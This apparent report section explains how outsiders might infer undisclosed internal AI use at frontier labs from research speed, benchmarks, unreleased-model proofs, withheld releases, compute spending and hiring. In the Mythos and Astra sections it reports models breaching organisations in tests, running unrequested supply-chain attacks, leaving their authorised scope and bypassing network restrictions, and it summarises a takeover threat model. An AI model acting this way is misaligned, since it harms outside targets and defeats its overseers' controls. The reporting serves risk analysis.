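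1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Suppose a firm uses AI for 40% of its research, and the AI does that work ten times as fast as people. If the firm secretly switched to a model that did the work instantly, its research would go from about 1.6 to only 1.7 times its speed without AI, despite the enormous gain in capability. If the firm instead kept its old model and used it for 80% of the work, its research would become more than twice as fast as before the change. Until AI covers nearly all of the work, outsiders who watch the pace of research are therefore much more likely to notice that a firm is using AI widely than that its AI is unusually good.

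The share in the formula is the share of total time the work took before the firm adopted AI. Measuring it after adoption is misleading. If AI does 40% of the work ten times as fast, that work then takes up only about 6% of the total time, so a survey of how staff spend their days would make it look trivial.

Firms more often publish the share of their *code* that AI writes, which is a different quantity. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time, and the AI-written half would have taken half of that time, AI now does 15% of the researcher's work. Research would be at most 1.18 times as fast, even if nobody had to check the code. Researchers spend the rest of their time choosing ideas, designing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results.

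A forecaster can also use the law to estimate how much of a firm's research work AI has sped up. If the research has become *S* times as fast and AI is the only cause, that share is at least 1 − 1/*S*. METR's central estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic implies a minimum of 47%, and the ends of its confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, imply 33% and 64%. These are minimums because they are calculated as if AI did its share instantly.

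Amdahl's law assumes that the tasks stay the same, but in research they may change. When experiments become easier to set up, researchers run more of them. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter were higher in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. If the extra experiments lead researchers to better ideas, progress could speed up by more than Amdahl's law would predict. But many of them may be of little value, and all of them need compute. OpenAI says that its compute supply grew significantly over the same period, and that compute may limit research more as other bottlenecks disappear.

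### How large a speed-up would be visible

The best score on the ECI has been rising by about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI. If we take this as one firm's normal rate, we can easily calculate how many extra points a speed-up would add.

| Rate of progress | Extra points after six months | Extra points after a year | Time to gain six extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times normal | 1.9 | 3.8 | 19 months |
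| 1.5 times normal | 3.8 | 7.5 | 10 months |
| 2 times normal | 7.5 | 15 | 5 months |

At the normal rate, a firm's score rises by 1.25 points a month. Releasing a model six weeks early would therefore put the firm 1.9 points ahead of its trend, as would six months of research at 1.25 times the normal speed. The choice of benchmarks and the computing time a model gets on each test can also shift a score.

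Suppose a firm's scores are normally distributed around its trend with a standard deviation of three points, an invented but reasonable figure. A score 7.5 points above the trend after six months is then about 23 times as probable if the firm's research has doubled in speed as if nothing has changed. A score 1.9 points above the trend is only about 1.2 times as probable under a 1.25-fold speed-up as under no change, so it is almost no evidence of a speed-up. A doubling would be visible within about half a year, but a 1.25-fold speed-up would take more than a year and a half to stand out clearly.

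Both ratios compare a speed-up from any cause with no speed-up, so they are not likelihood ratios for undisclosed AI use.

If outsiders see no acceleration for six months, they can largely rule out that the firm's *released* models have started improving twice as fast. They can't rule out that AI has made research a quarter faster, which would still be valuable to the firm and could reflect AI taking over a fifth or more of the work.

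### Slower releases with faster research

Released models may also improve more slowly while the firm's research speeds up. This happens if the firm waits longer and longer before releasing its best models, for instance to keep compute for its own research.

Suppose a firm's best internal model improves by 15 points a year, and the firm releases each model two months after finishing it. At the start of January, its research doubles in speed, to 30 points a year. Over that year, the firm gradually lengthens the delay from two months to eight, so the model it releases at the end of December is one it finished at the end of April.

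Over twelve months, customers have seen only six months of the firm's progress. Two of those six months were at the old pace and added 2.5 points, and four were at the new pace and added 10. The firm's public models have therefore improved by 12.5 points, less than the usual 15, while its internal models have improved by 30. The gap between them has grown from 2.5 points to 20.

While the release delay is growing, an outsider who fitted a trend to the released models would conclude that the firm was slowing down. Once the delay stops growing, the released models improve at 30 points a year, and if the firm then shortens the delay, they improve even faster. A sudden jump in released models can therefore result from research that sped up months earlier, or just from the firm releasing models it had held back.

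A forecaster who knows when the firm finished training each model can guard against this by using that date instead of the release date. METR could do this for Anthropic because it had access to the unreleased models. Without such access, the forecaster should allow for a range of delays between training and release, and treat a slow year of releases as only weak evidence against faster research.

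### Firms whose AI use is known

The best guide to how AI use appears from outside is a firm that has already disclosed it. Among software developers more generally, activity has risen much more than finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

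Amdahl's law can reconcile the first two numbers. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and releases come out 1.3 times as fast, coding would be about 36% of the work of producing a release. This estimate is rough because 180% was the top of the range and more coding activity does not necessarily mean faster coding. The downloads are another reason for caution, because a firm can release more software without users finding it more valuable.

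Results like these should lower a forecaster's expectations of how much advanced AI raises output. The earlier worked example gave advanced AI on its own a 60% chance of doubling a firm's output. If the chance is only 10%, the likelihood ratio of a doubling falls from 8 to about 2, and the probability that the firm has advanced AI rises from 5% to 10% instead of 30%. A doubling is then so much larger than AI's usual effect that it is only weak evidence of AI use, and the forecaster should look harder for other causes. For ordinary firms, a modest rise in releases alongside a much larger rise in code would fit AI use better.

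The gap between activity and progress is wider at frontier developers. OpenAI measured its coding agents' total running time in eight-hour workdays. Before June 2026, the agents ran for less time than people in the research organisation worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

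As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours may accomplish less than a person would in one, or spend the time on something nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures.

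Some of OpenAI's less dramatic evidence is more convincing. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen. Both changes suggest that agents had eased a bottleneck, which a count of running hours can't show, though neither proves that research as a whole sped up.

Anthropic's automation index, also from September 2026, comes closer to measuring responsibility for the work. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends partly on their judgement. Even if that 26% had become instantaneous, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. If METR's estimate of 1.9 is right, AI must also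 have sped up much of the remaining work, which fits Anthropic's account of AI as mainly an assistant.

The growth in AI use is therefore far larger than the measured growth in progress. Anthropic's published estimate of its speed-up is 1.7, less than a doubling, and METR's interval includes values above and below two. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), is more sceptical and reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. But OpenAI reports that agents' success on the tasks its researchers gave them generally rose between January and July, across several levels of difficulty.

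Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Agents may succeed more often at the tasks researchers choose to give them without getting better at a fixed set of harder tasks, especially if researchers learn which tasks to delegate. An outsider should give most weight to measures of the models the research produces, then to success on fixed tasks, and least to hours, tokens or lines of code. Those last three grow whenever a firm uses more AI, whether or not the AI helps.

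### Mathematics from unreleased models

Mathematical results are unusual among indirect signals because outsiders can sometimes check them completely. In 2026 they repeatedly came from models that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that in May the company shared a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, found while evaluating an unreleased model. The ten new results came from what the company called "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", as Willison (2026) noted on 1 August. Later that month, Anthropic announced that a version of Claude not yet open to the public had strengthened an older result connected with the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, this was an unintended byproduct of a request to resolve the hypothesis itself.

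How much such a result reveals about a model depends on whether the proof is correct, how much of it the model produced, and how many problems the firm tried before it found one the model could solve.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November has passed the most thorough checks. Alpöge and Claude wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written in Lean.) The volunteers checked four things:

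- The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts in number theory had vetted, is the right one.
- The library of 17 million lines compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that Alpöge's code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to several checking programs, some of which third parties had written in other programming languages.

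Two of the checking programs have been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says some repeat checks were still running on 22 November but the completed ones had found no errors. It also says the result extends to the related functions named after Dirichlet, though not automatically to wider classes of functions.

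Human understanding of the proof lags behind its verification. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Neither point gives a forecaster much reason to doubt that the proof is correct.

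OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are much more uneven. They cover 372 groups of related results, and computers have checked Lean versions of only about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported, and it later corrected others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

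One of the October results proves the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of the same consequences. Mathematicians who have worked through the proof told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that it combines well-known ideas in a surprising way and introduces no new concepts. This is evidence that the model can find hidden connections in a large literature, which is a different ability from inventing a new theory.

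A Lean check confirms only the statement in the code, which may differ from the claim in the accompanying paper. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that govern fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

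OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, deserves much less weight for now. The company announced in October that its model had proved that the theory exists on a firm mathematical footing, but it kept the 1,147-page argument private while five physicists examined it. After the physicists released the material, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argued that OpenAI had claimed far more than it proved. The post is one critic's judgement, but it also notes that the physicists' assessments of parts of the work remain highly incomplete.

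A model's correct proof is weaker evidence of what the model could do for the firm's other research if a person supplied the decisive idea. Alpöge has described steering the Riemann project towards a promising approach, after which Claude made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. After the Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

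The number of failures also matters, because solving ten problems out of ten would imply a far more reliable model than solving ten out of a thousand. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems to obtain the 372 groups of results, a success rate of about 9%. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had tried when it obtained the ten results in August. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

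Together, the checked proofs are very strong evidence that both companies had models with mathematical abilities beyond those of their released ones, but much weaker evidence that the companies' research had sped up. Proving a theorem takes little besides thought and a way to check the proof, whereas most AI research also depends on large experiments that take time and compute.

An announcement only shows the latest date by which a firm had a capability, because firms choose when to reveal results. Alpöge published his proof the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that he had consulted the company's chief executive beforehand and acknowledged that people could take a cynical view of the timing.

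Outsiders can test whether a result required a secret model by giving the best released model a similar budget and similar problems whose solutions are not yet public. OpenAI claimed that each of its ten August results cost less than $2,000 at the token prices of its released GPT-5.6 Sol, so a university department could afford to try this. If the released model solves such problems about as often as the firm did, the firm's results may be due more to patience and spending than to a hidden advance.

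## Reading unusual business decisions

A firm that gains a great deal from an undisclosed AI model may make choices that look like bad business, such as refusing to sell its best product. If outsiders can estimate what such a choice costs the firm, they can work out how large a benefit would justify it and check whether anything publicly known provides that benefit.

### The forgone-profit test

A decision is informative when it gives up visible profit that only a hidden benefit would repay. Call the profit the firm gives up V, the value of the benefits outsiders know about K, and the value of any hidden benefit H. A firm that wants to make money will go ahead only if K + H is greater than V, which means that:

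H > V − K

Suppose a developer could earn $400 million a quarter by selling a new model but keeps it for internal deployment. The firm can still earn $250 million by running an older model for customers on the same chips. Keeping the new model internal also spares it an expected $100 million in losses from customer misuse. These known benefits total $350 million, so there must be a hidden benefit worth more than $50 million a quarter. But if misuse would cost the firm $200 million, the known benefits exceed the lost profit, and an outsider has no reason to look for a hidden one.

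An analyst can easily set K too low by forgetting an ordinary benefit. Even a correct calculation shows only what the firm's managers believe, and they may be wrong about how useful their model is. The hidden benefit may also be something other than AI. For example, a firm that is secretly negotiating a merger can make choices that outsiders can't explain.

### Withholding a model, or the chips to run it

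The most obvious unusual decision is not to sell the best model. Outsiders see a developer announce a model without releasing it, or go unusually long without releasing a new one. Undisclosed advanced use would explain this if the model were worth more in the firm's own research than on the market. The strongest rival explanation is that release would be dangerous, and sometimes the government makes the decision instead of the firm. By late June 2026, the US government had used export controls to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable and had restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A firm may also hold back a model because it was disappointing, which was one explanation people offered for the absence of Claude 3.5 Opus.

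A firm can also move computing power from customers to internal work. Customers then notice tighter usage limits, slower responses or higher prices, even though the firm is buying more chips. Undisclosed advanced AI use would cause this if large numbers of internal agents were using chips that would otherwise serve customers. But the same changes would occur if demand had outgrown supply, or if the firm were training its next model.

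Anthropic's accounts suggest that an AI firm may be giving up revenue when it keeps compute for its own use. The company filed publicly for an initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, of which at most 27% went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic said in the filing that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute.

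Each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. If it had moved a tenth of its internal compute to customers and earned revenue at the same rate, it would have made about $4 billion more in six months. The true figure would probably be lower, because new customers may be worth less than existing ones and cloud partners take a cut, but Anthropic plainly gave up a lot of revenue. That doesn't point to undisclosed use of advanced AI, because much of the compute it kept from customers went into models it meant to sell them later. Any developer that expects its next model to earn more than its current one would do the same.

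### Spending more than the products justify

Some firms order more chips and data centres than their announced products seem able to pay for. This would make sense if a firm had an internal model that could turn computing power into research or profit. The main alternative explanation is that the firm expects much more demand for what it already sells.

Tom's Hardware added up the compute deals in Anthropic's filing and got a total of $782 billion to $807 billion for 2026 to 2036. It estimated that the five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. The company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup the spending, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

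Ordinary growth could close much of this gap quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualized, up 45% from the second quarter. Two more quarters of growth at that rate would bring annualized revenue to about $141 billion, which is more than the yearly cost of the five deals, though the company has other costs. Growth may slow, as Understanding AI warns, but a company whose revenue rose 14-fold in a year could bet on further growth without having a secret model. Anthropic can also back out of some of its commitments, including its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, which it can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

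Anthropic is also open about expecting AI to help build better AI. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this "closing the loop" as the company's core business plan, and notes its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The spending is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects internal deployment to matter a great deal, but poor evidence that the company has already achieved more than it admits.

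### Silence, security and trading profits

Firms usually give up less money when they stop publishing research, so the decision is weaker evidence of undisclosed AI use. Outsiders see fewer papers, or papers that leave out details the firm used to include. The firm might be hiding a method that its internal AI discovered, but it might equally be keeping ordinary methods from competitors. Chan and colleagues note that many frontier developers stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pretraining in 2024. When many firms disclose less at around the same time, the change does little to distinguish one from another. It is more informative when one group of researchers stops publishing on one subject while its rivals continue, although even when nuclear physicists stopped publishing during the war, outsiders could infer only that the subject had become important.

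Sudden security measures slow down research. A firm might still restrict which staff can use a model, isolate its computers from the internet or postpone a training run because it has a model worth stealing, or one that could cause harm if it escaped. But firms also tighten security after a breach, so an outsider should first check for a recent one. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's IPO filing also mentions that security concerns delayed the training of a powerful model, but that model may not have existed yet.

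Unexplained trading profits reverse the test, because outsiders can see the benefit but have to guess its cause. A firm whose model predicted prices better than anyone else's would do better to trade on the predictions than to sell them, because each buyer's trades would use up part of the advantage. The strongest rival explanation is luck. If 500 trading firms have normally distributed returns that vary independently around the same average, there is about an even chance that at least one will have a year more than three standard deviations above that average, and people will write about that firm.

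Hardware purchases can help reveal whether a trading house has trained its own frontier model, because training one would take a great many chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it, or two to three million, at the end of 2025. Buying 20,000 H100s would be a very large purchase for a trading house, but that would be at most 1% of what OpenAI was using.

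A developer might also enter an unrelated field, for example by founding a drug company instead of selling its model to existing ones. This risks driving away customers in that industry, who would be buying from a competitor. The risk would be worth taking if a hidden model could do most of the work, because the developer could earn the whole profit instead of just a subscription fee. However, companies with spare money often diversify. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, 2026), so it could enter almost any industry without a secret advantage.

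### Two measures of where the money goes

Two of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would let outsiders compare some of these decisions across firms and over time.

An AI developer divides its computing between training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference means running finished models for the firm's own work, including its coding and research agents. A shift towards it could be a sign that the firm is automating its AI research, especially if internal inference grows faster than the computing done for customers. Growth in internal inference alone is weaker evidence, because a growing company runs its models more for both itself and its customers.

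Chan and colleagues also describe the limits of this measure. An efficiency breakthrough can change the distribution without changing who does the work, and the share that goes to customers depends on the market and on investors. Companies may also categorize the same activity differently. They already track their compute closely but consider the figures highly sensitive, so outsiders must mostly rely on estimates.

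In the best-known estimate, now a historical one, You (2025) at Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at about $7 billion, with around $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI later found that final training runs also took up a minority of research compute at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

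OpenAI was already spending about 70% of its compute budget on research and development in 2024, so Anthropic's 66% in 2026 is not unusual for a frontier developer. Research experiments also explain why a developer can use far more compute than its released models required without having a hidden model. For more recent figures, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating the compute that five large developers use, including what they rent from other companies.

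The other metric is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = (compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending) × 100

If AI takes over work that people used to do, the capital share should rise as spending shifts from salaries to compute. But larger training runs also raise it. A firm that spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on compute has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute budget to train a bigger model, the share rises to 86%, though AI has not replaced anyone. More expensive chips or wasteful use of them would also raise the share. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute, which can show whether the extra money went to training or inference.

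For a listed company, outsiders can use compute as a share of *all* operating costs as a rough substitute for the capital share. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 compute and infrastructure costs at $7.33 billion out of $12.65 billion, or 58%. This substitute can be misleading, as the half-year figures show.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
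| Spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Share of that spent on serving customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Share spent on training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 51% | 66% |
| Compute and infrastructure as a share of all operating costs | 71% | 53% |

The share of compute that Anthropic kept for itself rose, as one would expect if AI were doing more of its research. But that share combines training with internal inference, and only a rise in internal inference would indicate automation. Compute as a share of all costs fell sharply, although METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. That share fell partly because sales and marketing costs, which include payments to cloud partners, grew 16-fold. These costs are unrelated to research, so a true capital share would exclude them.

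The filing can also be used to check outside estimates. Epoch AI had inferred from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, out of total costs of $9.7 billion. Its compute estimate was about 7% too low, but its estimate of total costs was 23% too low. A $1.5 billion legal settlement may account for about half of the error in the total. As a result, the estimate put compute at 70% of costs, when the real figure was 58%. A forecaster who relies on press reports should therefore not read much into a change of a few percentage points in compute's share of costs.

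### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case of a developer withholding its best model is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using the first version on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. Outsiders learned of it by accident about a month later. Anthropic's content management system made uploaded files public by default, which exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). After Fortune broke the story, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers and called it "a step change".

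The leak included two drafts of the same blog post, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara. The drafts described a new class of model above Opus, which had been Anthropic's most powerful line, and claimed that it was far ahead of any other model at hacking. They also called it "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic planned to start with a small group of customers who would evaluate its uses in cybersecurity, and to make it much more efficient before any general release.

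In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to a limited number of partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By late June, it had still not released the model to the public. Demand for its other models was soaring. Less than two months after a fundraising round in February, Anthropic reported that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Observers have offered four explanations for holding back its best product at such a time: the risk of hacking, the cost of serving the model, publicity before the IPO, and the advantage of keeping the model for its own research.

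The hacking explanation fits how Anthropic picked its first customers, which was for their work on security rather than how much they would pay. Later events also suggest that the danger was real. The US government restricted two other new models within months. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. But Anthropic sold Opus 4.7, so the danger was not confined to the models it withheld. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that Mythos did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training.

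A shortage of chips is a more plausible reason than the expense of running Mythos. If Mythos cost five times as much to run as a cheaper model, each of its answers would have displaced about five from that model. The expense would not have been a good enough reason by itself, since Anthropic could have charged more for Mythos. Even at the same prices, a model that cost five times as much to run would have cost about 75 cents for every dollar of revenue, up from the 15 cents or so that the company spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026.

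If a shortage was the main reason, Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview once it had more chips. In May, it began renting capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity built up, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison quotes. Mythos Preview remained unreleased, but this is only weak evidence against the shortage explanation. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so existing products may have absorbed the new chips.

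Publicity was certainly valuable to Anthropic. The Decoder predicted in March that Anthropic and OpenAI would time the release of their strongest models to suit their planned IPOs. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, so each extra dollar per share would raise about $800 million. A reputation for having a model too powerful to sell might plausibly add a dollar to the share price. But a careless leak reflected badly on a company that was about to advise others on security, and the Capybara draft still had the old name in its subtitle. Anthropic also did not sell its shares until November. Publicity could explain an impressive announcement in April much better than it could explain the months of lost sales that followed.

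The remaining explanation is that Anthropic withheld Mythos to gain an internal advantage. Its staff had the model from February, and METR's findings suggest that the company benefited from using it internally. But staff would also have used Mythos if Anthropic had withheld it because it was worried about hackers, short of chips or hoping for publicity, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and internal use hardly helps identify the reason.

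According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. That suggests it does care whether its models help competitors, and that it would not need to withhold a whole model to deny them that help if the blocking works. By September, the company was selling Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, while using the unreleased Model 2 internally.

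The danger of hacking and the shortage of chips seem enough to explain the restricted release, so the forgone-profit test does not require us to infer a hidden benefit. This kind of signal can also appear too late to help anyone discover a model. Anthropic's use of Mythos was undisclosed for about a month, from 24 February until the leak, and during that time outsiders could not see the company refusing to sell a model they didn't know existed.

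### OpenAI's Astra decisions

OpenAI's decisions about Astra are easier to interpret, because its restrictions also applied to its own staff. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused internal work on the model unless the work met stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later, on 3 September, after putting safeguards in place. The released version refused advanced hacking requests.

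The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. The Next Web gives the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked Astra to do this, and the targets were outside its assignment. The institute reported the results only after the release, but they came from outside OpenAI and support the reason the company had given.

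Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These results are weaker evidence than the British ones because OpenAI ran the tests itself and outsiders know the results through the press. But OpenAI also announced a pause in other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent bypassed its network restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

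A firm that withheld a model to exploit it internally would be unlikely to stop using it. Suppose that firms with a sincere safety reason restrict their own use of a withheld model half the time, and firms seeking an internal advantage do so one time in twenty. Seeing such a restriction would then multiply the odds in favour of the safety explanation by ten. Anthropic is not known to have restricted its own use of Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, so this reasoning gives its explanation less support.

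### How a delay widens the gap

A firm that delays a release for sincere safety reasons still widens the gap between its internal and public models, unless it also stops improving the internal ones. At 15 points of improvement a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month delay adds 5 points to the gap. A forecaster who accepts the safety explanation and sees no sign of concealment should therefore still raise their estimate of the gap.

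*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a model's public release is dangerous when the company is already using it internally. In its simplified account of an AI takeover, a company first uses a model internally to automate AI research, and that model helps build a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor, which may have the desire and the ability to take control. Testing the successor before release would probably come too late, because the earlier model has already determined its goals. Meanwhile, the delay leaves governments and the public with less understanding of what AI can do, keeps the strongest models in fewer hands, and deprives safety researchers outside the company of better tools.

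The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal deployment. It suggests that companies release models that could nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research.

There are serious objections to early release, several of which the post raises. Withholding a model probably reduces the short-term risk that someone will use it to make a biological weapon or attack computer systems, and it gives defenders time to prepare. Public release also helps rival developers, through direct use or distillation, which speeds up the whole field. The post calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of releasing early. A delay might also make it easier to win support later for limits on internal deployment. The post's recommendation is tentative and rests on the judgement that the danger from models of roughly Mythos's ability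 is still low.

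## Reading slower hiring and job cuts

Apart from compute, staff are the largest cost of research, and outsiders can partly see how many people a firm hires. If AI does work that people used to do, the firm should hire less or cut jobs without producing less. But Anthropic, the developer with the best-documented speed-up, nearly tripled its staff in the year its research sped up.

### From less work to fewer staff

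Automation affects new hires before it affects total headcount. Suppose a firm has 100 junior engineers and each year replaces the 30% who leave or are promoted. If AI takes over their work and the firm stops hiring juniors but dismisses nobody, it still has 70 juniors after a year and 49 after two. Hiring falls to zero at once, while junior headcount takes about two years to halve, so hiring is the better signal for an outsider who can see both.

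Hiring can also lag behind automation if a company sidelines its researchers first, and Toner and colleagues class employment patterns as a trailing indicator.

A firm may also use the hours it saves to take on more projects or move staff to other work, a possibility that *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance work, raises for automated reviews. The paper also warns that the cases left to people may take more labour than average. If AI handles 90 of every 100 cases, but each of the other ten takes a person five times as long as a routine case, AI has saved only 64% of the labour.

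AI is therefore more likely to slow hiring in departments with a fixed amount of work. An accounts department has only so many invoices to process, whereas a research department rarely runs out of ideas to test. But a model that anyone can buy may be good enough to process invoices, so slower hiring in accounts may not be a sign of undisclosed advanced AI.

### The bottleneck model

AI can even make staff more valuable until it can do their whole job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) explain why by extending a model that the economist Michael Kremer introduced in 1993, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the result. Gans and Goldfarb add a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that have not been automated.

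In an example with invented numbers, a researcher works 40 hours a week on four tasks: choosing an experiment, coding it, running it and interpreting the results. The quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it, and ten hours gives a quality of 1. Output is the four qualities multiplied together, so it starts at 1, with ten hours on each task.

AI then takes over the coding, also at a quality of 1. The researcher can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other tasks, which raises their quality to 1.33. Output is now 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33 × 1, or about 2.4.

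| Tasks AI does | Researcher's hours on each remaining task | Output if AI's quality is 1 | AI quality above which handing over the latest task raises output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 4 |

An AI that codes half as well as the researcher is already worth using, because of the hours it frees. But to take over the last task without lowering output, the AI has to be four times as good at it as the researcher was at the start, because the researcher now spends the whole week on it. (A firm that also counts the researcher's salary would switch somewhat earlier.)

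When AI does two or three of the tasks, each researcher produces four times as much. A firm that wants the same amount of research then needs only a quarter of the researchers, but one that can use more than four times as much has reason to hire. Once AI can do the last task well enough, the firm needs no researchers. Headcount can therefore rise as a job is automated and collapse at the end. Chan and colleagues cite the model for this reason, and expect that headcount could stay high or even grow while some activity, such as setting the direction of research, still depends on people.

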